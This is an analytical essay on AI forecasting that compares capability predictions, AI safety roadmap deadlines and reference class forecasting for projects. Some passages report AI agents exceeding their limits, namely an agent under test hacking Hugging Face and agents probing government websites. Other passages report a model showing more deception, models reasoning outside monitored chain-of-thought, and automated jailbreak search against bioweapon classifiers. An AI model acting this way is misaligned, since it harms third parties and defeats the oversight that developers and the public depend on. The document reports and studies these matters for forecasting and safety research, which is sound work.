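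Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and so had a commercial interest in AI's success, made one of the best forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems. He said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one and might do it within a year or 18 months. A competitor's AI solved one after 20 months. The Clay institute's president, who had no product to sell, was much less accurate. He said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

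Computers can check proofs, which probably helped. Alpöge wrote his in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. It was 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof checkers had accepted it. By contrast, the earlier Millennium solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, won its prize more than seven years after it was published.

Exam scores have also risen quickly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests. The best model scored 8% on the full exam in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. This rise counts as early only if somebody had forecast a slower one.

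### The automated research intern

OpenAI's automated research intern is the best-known recent target that a company says it met on time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had one. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

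Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI itself set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the grade. In March 2026 the target had been an "autonomous" intern rather than an "automated" one, according to a summary of Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). The change seems fairly minor, since interns normally work under direction and Altman had originally promised an assistant.

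A larger weakness of the definition is that it gives no success rate. People intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, so the agents presumably needed help with most tasks that take days. A system that only occasionally finishes such a task without help would meet a loose reading of the target but fail a strict one.

OpenAI reported that its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output, but the figure measures how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total.

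OpenAI therefore met the target on time with a supervised tool. Its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be easier to grade if the company published a required success rate now and let outsiders measure performance against it.

### Late products and a fast one

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger grades the prediction as missed, and ten years later hospitals still employ and train radiologists. AI could read scans well and still not replace radiologists, because a hospital would have to trust it not to miss a potentially fatal tumour on scans that nobody else looks at.

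Apple was late with a much less dangerous product, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, Siri. In June 2024 it announced that the new Siri would draw on a user's messages and calendar and act inside apps, but in March 2025 it postponed these features. An assistant that finds the right flight in an inbox prepared for a demonstration may still fail when millions of people use it with their own untidy inboxes.

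Coding assistants spread much faster. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Even so, AI Forecast Ledger records a miss for the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

Programmers act as a human backstop for coding assistants, which lets them use a tool that often fails. But a backstop can't be the whole explanation, because personal assistants also ask their users to confirm purchases and still struggled to find users. The cost of checking matters as well. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, checking the AI's attempt takes c minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task, the average time is

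c + (1 − p) × T

so the AI saves time only if c is less than p × T. A programmer with a four-hour task, a 50% chance of success and a half-hour check spends two and a half hours on average and saves an hour and a half. Someone who can order dinner in three minutes, and needs two and a half to check an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, spends slightly longer than before. A radiologist who has to read the whole scan to check the AI's answer saves no time at all, although a second opinion may still catch more tumours.

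### Do three features predict lateness?

The table sorts nine cases by whether a computer can check the result, how serious an error would be, and whether a person reviews the output. "Workplace agents" refers to Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger also grades as missed.

| Case | Automatic check? | Cost of an error | Human review? | Against forecast |
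|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal | Partly | Low | Yes | Early |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Low | Yes | Early |
| Coding assistants | Mostly | Usually low | Yes | On time or early |
| Research intern | Partly | Usually low | Yes | On time, by OpenAI's account |
| 85% on SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | Low | No | Slightly late |
| Workplace agents | Seldom | Medium | Yes | Late |
| Rebuilt Siri | Seldom | Medium | Often not | Late |
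| Replacing radiologists | No | High | No | Late |
| Self-driving cars | No | High | No | Late |

Each feature sorts eight of the nine cases correctly. Automatic checking and the consequences of an error both misclassify the SWE-Bench target, and human review misclassifies workplace agents. Because the first two features divide the cases in the same way, the table can't show which of them matters.

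If lateness had nothing to do with automatic checking, a split at least this good would occur by chance about 4% of the time (5 in 126). That figure holds only if the nine cases are independent, and several depend on the same language models. The cases are also well known, and it is easy to rate a task as hard to check after learning that it was late.

Grace's 2016 list is a better test because she wrote it before anyone knew the results. On that list, whether a computer can automatically check a task does not predict whether the milestone came early or late. Of the six milestones that came early, about half are hard for a computer to check, including giving good answers to questions with no definite answer. Five milestones the researchers expected by 2022 were still unmet when Alexander graded them. Three were video games, where the computer keeps score and mistakes do no harm. The other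 two were folding laundry and handling telephone banking.

Most of the milestones on that list required AI to succeed only once or in a test, whereas the late products in the table had to work for customers. The three features may therefore be of little use for predicting when a first success will come, but more useful for predicting how long dependable use will take after that. Human review differs from the other two because it depends on what the forecaster predicted as well as on the task. Hinton's forecast was wrong, but with the same technology, a forecast that AI would help radiologists read scans within ten years would have been right.

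## Have AI safety milestones slipped?

Safety research has no well-known equivalent of Grace's list of 32 capabilities, so anyone grading it has to start from the dates companies and governments set for themselves. Most of these dates are targets rather than forecasts.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the boldest milestone, which was to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) announced a 2027 goal for Anthropic's interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original wording of dated goals that the company has since completed, changed or dropped. The table also covers promises companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and two deadlines connected with the European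 Union's AI Act.

| Kind | Target | Set | Due | Finish line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI: "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" | July 2023 | July 2027 | Evidence that convinces other researchers | Unsolved; OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 |
| Research | Anthropic: "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | "By 2027" | No test given | Not reached |
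| Research | Anthropic: automated search for jailbreaks that "matches or exceeds" outside testers | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Comparison of the findings | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Research | Anthropic: "a prototype" of "provable inference" | April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Working prototype | Met on time |
| Research | Anthropic: "systematic 'alignment assessments'" and checks on training data | February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Several, some of them vague | Partly met; retired on 19 October 2026 |
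| Paperwork | Anthropic: "comprehensive internal report" on data retention | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Finished report | Met on 29 March 2026 |
| Paperwork | Anthropic: choose and begin one to three security projects | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Projects under way | Met by 2 April 2026 |
| Paperwork | Anthropic: inventory of what extreme security would need | April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Inventory and cost analysis | Date moved; met on 30 September 2026 |
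| Paperwork | Anthropic: "a set of ambitious policy proposals" | February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Published proposals | Met by 8 July 2026 |
| Paperwork | Seoul signatories: safety frameworks | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published framework | Met by some signatories |
| Law | EU: technical standards for the AI Act | May 2023 | April 2025 | Finished standards | Missed |
| Law | EU: duties for high-risk AI systems | 2024 | August 2026 | Duties take effect | In 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 or later |

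### Solving alignment in four years

OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it align stronger systems. The company first needed a way to tell whether the automated researcher was trustworthy. One proposed check was to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the company's methods caught them.

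OpenAI said in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so. Most safety goals have no test this clear, but OpenAI still did not say how many researchers it had to convince. If it had named 50 outside experts and promised to persuade 40 of them, anyone could check whether it had succeeded.

The company also promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the team never received close to that much. One of them said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until a large final instalment. A fixed yearly amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its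 supply annually, five units a year would be 5% of the total in the first year but only 0.6% in the fourth.

OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when both of its leaders resigned. Other staff continued to work on alignment. But 41 of the 48 months have now passed, and Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

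OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the deadline for its four-year goal of solving the alignment problem. If the alignment plan still depends on such a system, it will overrun its schedule by at least 17%, even if the system arrives on time and solves the problem at once. OpenAI will almost certainly miss the deadline, though it hasn't passed yet.

### Two dates for interpretability

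Besides setting a goal for 2027, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On his own estimates, the diagnostic tool would probably come several years after the systems it was most needed for. He seems to have chosen the 2027 goal based on when the tool would be needed, so missing that goal would not show that his forecast was wrong.

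The milestone of detecting most model problems by 2027 is also hard to grade. "By 2027" could mean in four weeks or in a year, and nobody has a complete list of model problems to check a tool against. In an Anthropic experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The company could turn this into a test by planting 100 different flaws and counting how many its tools found, and how often they raised false alarms on models without flaws. Planted flaws might still be easier to find than natural ones, just as a prepared demonstration is easier for an AI system than a customer's request.

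In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand models fully. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that they don't mention in their written reasoning. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

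The 2027 goal was to detect problems, and the team has moved closer to that by giving less attention to complete explanations, so it has not quite abandoned the goal. The longer-term ambition seems to have suffered more. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. Two leading teams have stepped back from the same ambition, so the cause is probably the difficulty of the research and not just one company's budget.

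Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has a narrower aim. ARIA, a government agency that funds research, committed £59 million to it. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would produce mathematical evidence that another AI stays within agreed limits of risk in a particular setting, such as running an electricity grid. Success would be easier to judge than for "solving alignment", because an engineer can inspect both the evidence and the description of the grid it relies on. But the programme could spend its money on schedule without producing a working gatekeeper, so its end date is a poor forecast of when one will exist.

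### Goals that finished on time

Anthropic's roadmap goals have a much better record. The most impressive result concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders who find them, and it aimed to build an automated method that found at least as much as all of those outsiders combined. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months.

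Anthropic designed this test and judged the results itself. Its original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison it describes covers only biological ones. Even so, the standard was demanding, because the method was compared with the best human attempt each time.

The roadmap gives exact dates, so we can calculate overruns.

| Goal | Days planned | Days taken | Overrun |
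|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 316 | 229 | −28% |
| Data retention report | 41 | 38 | −7% |
| Prototype of provable inference | 181 | 181 | 0% |
| Beginning security projects | 41 | 42 | 2% |
| Policy proposals | 132 | 139 | 5% |
| Security inventory | 43 | 181 | 321% |
| Alignment assessments and training-data checks | 224 | – | Retired |

The six finished goals have a median overrun of about 1% and a mean of 49%. The security inventory accounts for the difference. Anthropic postponed it to put the same people on broader security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. The inventory has no overrun when measured from the revised date, so the choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for railways.

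Anthropic's punctuality is also partly a result of how it sets its goals. It intends them to be "ambitious, yet achievable", and in February 2026 it separated them from broader recommendations for the industry that it could not commit to following alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that "public goals" of this kind are not commitments. In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises only to try not to weaken a goal on the grounds that it can't carry it out.

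### What an overrun percentage leaves out

Anthropic retired the one goal that was mainly about alignment, so the calculation above excludes it. The company had kept its published principles for Claude up to date and made interpretability part of its assessments. But it had not tested its arguments that Claude was aligned as thoroughly as it intended. It had also stopped routinely running a new check on training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

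This check looked for conflicts with Anthropic's principles that Claude itself could detect, so it would also find nothing if Claude couldn't recognise the problem. Dropping a useless check is sensible, but finding nothing doesn't show that this one was useless.

Anthropic is now reconsidering which alignment goals are worth setting. The only remaining alignment promise with a deadline in its roadmap is to publish any new version of Claude's principles within 90 days of releasing or internally deploying a model trained on it. In the same roadmap, Anthropic warns that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

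One way to include a retired goal is to count it as later than every finished one. The median overrun for Anthropic's seven goals then rises only from 1% to 2%, but the mean can't be calculated because the retired goal has no finish date. For the two broad research goals, the superalignment plan and the 2027 interpretability goal, even the median is unknown because neither has finished. A fairer summary would report the share of goals that finished and their overruns.

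A company can also redefine a goal while working toward it. After building its prototype of provable inference, a technique for showing that an output came from a particular model, Anthropic switched to the broader term "inference verification". It described the security inventory's goal as "broadly achieved", although the work lacked the planned focus on physical security controls. Both changes have reasonable explanations, but a grader who reads only "completed" would miss the changes.

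Some safeguards are due when a model reaches a certain level of ability rather than on a set date. Anthropic, for example, plans to extend its protections once a model could significantly help teams of experts make weapons more harmful than past pandemics. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Raising such a threshold can delay a safeguard without any deadline being missed.

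Other goals are too broad for anyone to judge whether they are late. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) uses "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" as the heading for its first measure of success, but the heading alone doesn't name a specific result to check.

A safety milestone can also lapse, because a method for monitoring one model may not work on the next. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that had declared monitoring solved in 2025 would have had to resume work on it a year later.

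### Published frameworks and legal deadlines

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to explain which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do to avoid them. Most of the leading American developers published their frameworks on time, but several signatories did not. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. Publishing a framework on time is only weak evidence that a company can control a dangerous model.

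The European delay shows how one late task can hold up another. The AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to manage risks and allow for human oversight. Technical standards turn these duties into detailed instructions, and a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The European Commission asked the standards bodies to finish by April 2025, which would have given companies more than a year to prepare before the duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the standards were not ready in time.

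In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so this would stretch a 24-month timetable to 40 months, an overrun of 67%, which is well above the typical delay for a software project. But companies had lobbied for a postponement, and legislators can move a date for political reasons, so the delay is weak evidence of how long it takes to make an AI system safe.

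### When safety work delays a model

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some of the work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but that the largest planned training run remained on hold while the company studied smaller ones. OpenAI also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

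Safeguards that work should sometimes cause delays. Suppose one new model in five is unsafe, and a safety test catches 80% of the unsafe models but also wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The test will fail 24% of models, so a company that tests ten has only a 6% chance that all of them will pass. If it releases all ten on schedule, outsiders should suspect that the test is weaker than advertised or that managers are ignoring it.

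The August pause is a mixed example, because an earlier safeguard had failed. In July an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that this caught OpenAI's officials unaware. Even with the new measures, agents later probed government websites in unexpected ways, and OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

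OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a working safeguard, because tests revealed the problem before customers had the model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay for customers was short.

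Catching a misaligned model can count as a success for testing, but it doesn't help anyone build an aligned one. It can also count as a setback for alignment, because it shows that training produced a misaligned model.

Outsiders also can't easily confirm why a company has paused. Liu quotes sceptics who suspected the pause was marketing, or thought "safety" might become an excuse for a disappointing training run. But OpenAI had reason not to slow down, since its investors were already unhappy that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. A company could answer the sceptics by publishing its pass mark before the test and letting outside evaluators see the results.

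Anthropic has since slowed down too. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Pushes Back Training of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026) adds that Anthropic delayed training its newest model to strengthen security and improve alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay released with the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still rejects a complete halt to AI development but proposes laws to limit its speed.

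These delays make it harder to compare capability dates with safety dates. If a company waits for its safeguards, late safety work delays its models too. If it doesn't wait, the models arrive on time, and the public may learn only through an accident that the safeguards were late.

### Is safety work systematically late?

Anthropic finished five of its seven closed goals early or within a week of the original date. But a company with only an even chance of finishing each goal that promptly would still do at least this well 23% of the time. The goals also cover only eight months at one company. They are too few to show that Anthropic is punctual, and they certainly don't show that it is usually late.

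The two broad research goals don't show whether milestones have slipped either, because neither is clearly past its due date. Counting them as missed today would be misleading, however unlikely they are to be met.

Anthropic finished its narrow goals, such as beating human testers at finding jailbreaks, but its broader aims of aligning models and understanding them remain unfinished or no longer have a date. Alignment may be harder. But the broader goals are also vague, which is a reason to distrust their dates, because a research team that can't say what would count as success has little basis for estimating when it will succeed.

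Five more of Anthropic's goals are due between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027. They cover policy, security, and the monitoring of people and AI systems inside the company. They will nearly double the number of results, but none requires Anthropic to show that its models are aligned.

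## Which past projects are a fair comparison?

Nobody has yet achieved a goal as broad as aligning superintelligence, so anyone who wants to correct a forecast of its completion date has to use the record of other projects. Reference class forecasting is a formal way to do this. Kahneman and Tversky outlined it in 1979 as a remedy for the planning fallacy, and Britain made it compulsory for large public projects in 2003. The calculation is easy, but it is much harder to choose past projects that resemble the new one, and the choice can change the forecast by years.

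### From a class to an uplift

The method has four steps.

1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. Calculate how far each of them overran, and sort the results from smallest to largest.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that range. Without good evidence that it is safer or riskier than the others, treat it as a typical member.
4. Choose an acceptable risk of overrunning and read off the uplift. For a planner who accepts a 20% risk, this is the overrun that 80% of the past projects did not exceed.

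If F(x) is the share of past projects that overran by x or less, and r is the accepted risk, the uplift u satisfies

F(u) = 1 − r

and the corrected forecast is the original estimate multiplied by (1 + u).

The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) provides these distributions for British planners. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects compiled them, largely from a database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's. Suppose a department has just given final approval to a software project it expects to take 24 months.

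| Reference class | Uplift for a 50% risk | Forecast | Uplift for a 20% risk | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,318 IT projects worldwide | 0% | 24 months | 58% | 38 months |
| 36 British IT projects | 51% | 36 months | 140% | 58 months |

The British class meets the consultants' minimum of 20 projects. But only about seven of its projects overran by more than 140%, so a few unusual ones could have changed that figure a lot. The worldwide median delay of zero is also well below the typical delay of 24% in the 2012 study of public-sector IT projects. Using the uplift for railways would give a cautious forecast of 39 months, almost the same as for worldwide IT. Narrowing the class from worldwide IT to British IT changes the forecast far more.

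At the third step, planners can argue that their project is safer than average. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives the example of a specialist hospital with a planned construction time of 28 months. The starting uplift of 39% raises the forecast to 39 months. If the planners deal with some of the usual causes of delay, such as an inexperienced contractor, the uplift falls to about 30% and the forecast to 36 months. This adjustment brings back the inside view, so the guidance recommends independent verification before anyone reduces the uplift. The guidance puts software in the same category as "leading edge projects", with starting uplifts of 54% for time and 200% for cost.

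Estimates made before there is a detailed plan need larger uplifts. For IT costs, the uplift that leaves a 20% risk of overrun is 50% at final approval but 111% at the first outline. However, the gap is exactly 61 percentage points for IT, railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and trains. The consultants probably measured it on some types of project and applied it to the rest, so the gap is weak evidence about early software estimates.

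The official cost uplifts in the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) are averages that leave out the highest and lowest 5% of overruns. This keeps a few disasters from dominating the budget, but it also leaves out much of the risk of very large overruns. The guidance allows a higher uplift for a particularly novel scheme but doesn't give the size of the increase, which is the figure an AI developer would most want.

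### Does the method improve forecasts?

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles and reports generally positive results, with important exceptions. One of the positive results came from 420 Turkish building projects, where the method was more accurate than the usual cost estimates, especially before the design was complete.

Many such studies apply the method to finished projects. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) instead examined forecasts that British planners had made with it. An official study of 50 large public projects from before 2003 had found an average cost overrun of 38%. The average was 5% among 39 transport projects approved afterwards. But 35 of the later projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than most public works, so the method probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

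Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had simulated individual risks instead. The American budgets were supposed to give a 70% chance of avoiding an overrun, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. The British budgets were supposed to give a 50% chance, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. The American shortfall is too large to be explained by chance, while the British result is consistent with a true rate of 50%.

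Even in Britain, individual forecasts remained poor, with final costs ranging from 58% below the estimate to 176% above it. As with the students and their computer assignments, the method seems to have corrected the average error without identifying which projects would go badly. Park's data also exclude cancelled projects.

Other studies found little or no gain. Icelandic road planners had no clear reason to adopt reference class forecasting, because their forecasts were already fairly accurate. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (Themsen, 2019) follows a Danish project worth 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives despite using the method. Themsen argues that the people who produce the estimates bring their own interests to the new method too. The case shows that using the method doesn't guarantee success, though one project can't show whether it helps on average.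 A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the uplifts would have stopped some bad dams and some good ones, without improving economic performance overall.

The method can also change how people behave. A sponsor who expects an uplift may submit a lower estimate, and a manager with a generous budget may spend all of it.

A 2017 review by Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness outside engineering projects. There is therefore decent evidence that the method helps with roads and buildings, but hardly any that it helps with research whose success is uncertain, which is the most important gap for AI.

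### Five tests for a fair class

Cantarelli and colleagues describe one study in which the method outperformed other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Planners tend to overestimate how unusual their own project is, so "ours is different" is not a good enough reason to reject a class of past projects. Five tests make judging similarity less arbitrary.

- **A defined finish line.** A bridge opens on a particular day. If people disagree about whether a project has finished, they can't agree on its overrun.
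- **Forecasts recorded beforehand.** Someone who recalls an estimate after the result may remember it as closer, or sillier, than it was.
- **A sample that nobody picked for its results.** Ten famous disasters do not show how often disasters happen.
- **Similar novelty.** A team that has built five payroll systems knows more about the sixth than anyone knew about the first.
- **Similar incentives.** A company courting investors may announce earlier dates than a laboratory that gains nothing from optimism.

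The table applies these tests to eight candidate classes of project. The last two columns give rough judgements of how each class compares with making a new AI product dependable.

| Class | Delay or success rate | Finish line? | Earlier forecasts? | Unpicked sample? | Novelty | Similar incentives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects | One in five over 58% late | Yes | Yes | Partly | Lower | Partly |
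| First-of-a-kind nuclear plants | Costs at least double on average for all nuclear plants | Yes | Yes | Partly | Similar | Partly |
| Certified aircraft software | Few original schedules are public | Yes | Seldom public | No | Lower | No |
| Drug development | About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval | Yes | Partly | Yes | Similar | Partly |
| Defence programmes with immature technology | Development costs about 35% over | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Similar | Partly |
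| Self-driving cars | From on time to over 350% late | Disputed | Yes | No | Similar | Yes |
| The seL4 kernel | Succeeded, with about 20 person-years of proof work | Yes | No | No | Similar | No |
| Millennium Prize Problems | Three of seven solved in 26 years | Yes | Few | Yes | Higher | No |

IT projects have the best data, but most of them combine parts that already work somewhere else, so their data doesn't reflect the possibility that nobody knows how to build the product. The records also leave out most abandoned projects.

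The figure for nuclear plants mixes new designs with repeats of old ones. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, the first reactor of its design to begin construction, was due in 2009 and entered regular service in 2023, but people often cite it because it was so late. There are too few first-of-a-kind reactors to give a reliable distribution. Mistakes in building reactors are also harder to undo than mistakes in AI, since a team that has poured the wrong concrete can't try again the same afternoon, as a software team can.

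The defence data come closer to isolating the effect of novelty. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, reported that development costs had risen by an average of about 35% in weapons programmes that began with immature technology and about 5% in those that began with mature technology. The difference is more useful than either figure because both groups had the same customer and similar incentives. But the programmes with immature technology may also have been harder in other ways, and the figures measure increases in cost, not delays.

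Engineers have made complex aircraft software very dependable, but they start from detailed requirements, which AI developers seldom have. Those requirements can still be wrong. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

The same limit applies to seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of a system that controls access to the hardware. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code matched an exact specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, and the proof took roughly ten times as much work. But seL4 is a single project, famous because it succeeded, so it doesn't show that assurance generally takes ten times as much work as building a working product.

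Drug development statistics are unusual because they include the failures. A molecule entering human trials is promising, much like an AI demonstration, but about nine in ten never become products. AI products probably fail less often, because developers can retrain a model but a drug company can't repair a molecule in the same way.

Of the past projects, self-driving cars most resemble other AI products, but they are famous partly for being late. Grace's list of 32 AI milestones does better on the first three tests, but it mostly records first successes, so it can't show how much longer dependable use takes.

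### Two different tasks

Making a working AI product dependable resembles an engineering project, because the developers have a system that succeeds some of the time, they can count its failures, and customers can say what would be good enough. IT projects, defence programmes and self-driving cars are reasonable comparisons, although none passes every test.

Solving alignment may be more like open research. Nobody knows whether a general method exists, and experts might not agree that someone had found it. Planners of fusion power stations have a similar problem because nobody has built one yet. Brown, Lux and Cowan recommended that these planners compare their projects with other kinds of project that are similarly new and complex. But fusion planners know that the finished station has to supply electricity at a tolerable price, while alignment researchers still disagree about what a solution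 would have to do.

Overruns can be measured only for projects that finish. Suppose four research programmes in ten never succeed, and the other six take twice as long as planned. An uplift of 100% gives the right date for the six that succeed, but a new programme still has only a 60% chance of finishing by that date, and a larger uplift would not raise that chance. For work like this, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of success separately from the time success would take.

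Open mathematical problems are a useful comparison because it is clear when one has been solved, and the unsolved ones stay on the list. But the Clay Mathematics Institute chose the Millennium Prize Problems partly because they had resisted solution for so long, so they are probably harder than a typical research problem. They also have no original schedule against which to measure a delay.

Alignment projects with a defined test, such as Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks or a monitor for a known kind of misbehaviour, are closer to engineering than to open research.

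### Is the outside view just a choice of analogy?

The most obvious objection is that a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing a suitable class. The forecast for the 24-month software project could be 38 months or 58, depending on the class, even though both classes consist of IT projects and both forecasts accept the same risk. A narrower class should be more similar to the new project, but it contains fewer cases. A study of 52 projects found that matching on more features made the forecasts more accurate, but the smaller classes made them less reliable.

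In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people discussing AI used "outside view" to mean extending a trend, deferring to experts, or even dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. People then trust the other methods because reference class forecasting has a good record, though those methods have no such record of their own. He recommended that people drop the term and say which method they are using.

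One reviewer replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that it is enough to ask what someone means. Another commenter still found the term useful for distinguishing arguments based on broad patterns from arguments about how something works. These are fair defences of the term, but they don't make a weak comparison stronger. Kokotajlo distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, seL4 is an analogy, and so is the self-driving car industry when someone uses it to forecast alignment.

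The objection that AI now speeds up the work itself is harder to answer. From 2000 to the end of 2025, the seven Millennium problems spent a combined total of about 156 years unsolved, and mathematicians solved one, a rate of about 0.6% per problem per year. One success is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it was probably below 3%. Even at 3%, the chance of solving at least two of the remaining six in a single year would be about 1%. AI solved one in September 2026 and helped to solve another in November. A forecaster who relied on the historical rate would have been badly wrong, because the way people do mathematics had changed.

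Some older classes of project are still useful comparisons, because AI can't speed up every step. It can write a proof faster, but it can't make a patient respond to a drug sooner, and a company that needs a year of customer use to uncover rare failures still needs much of that year. AI could probably greatly reduce the labour behind a proof like seL4's, but people might still argue over the specification.

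A forecast may also already include the speed-up from AI. If a company promises a product in two years because it expects AI to do half the work, moving that date earlier would count the same help twice. If the company left AI out of its forecast, the work could finish early. Uncertainty about how much AI will help is therefore a reason to allow for both earlier and later dates.

Combining classes reduces the temptation to choose a convenient one. A forecaster can weight each class by its similarity to the new project and average the probabilities. In the software example, 80% of the worldwide projects would finish within 38 months, compared with about 52% of the British ones, if we draw a straight line between the published figures. With equal weights, the combined chance is 66%. A planner who wants an 80% chance therefore needs to allow between 38 and 58 months.

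The planner can also combine past results with the details of the project itself, as the Department for Transport report recommends. In one simulation study, a combined forecast had smaller errors than either method alone. But averaging can't remove a flaw that all the classes share, such as leaving out abandoned projects, so a forecast for alignment needs at least one class, such as drug trials, that counts failed attempts.

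## How should alignment timelines be adjusted?
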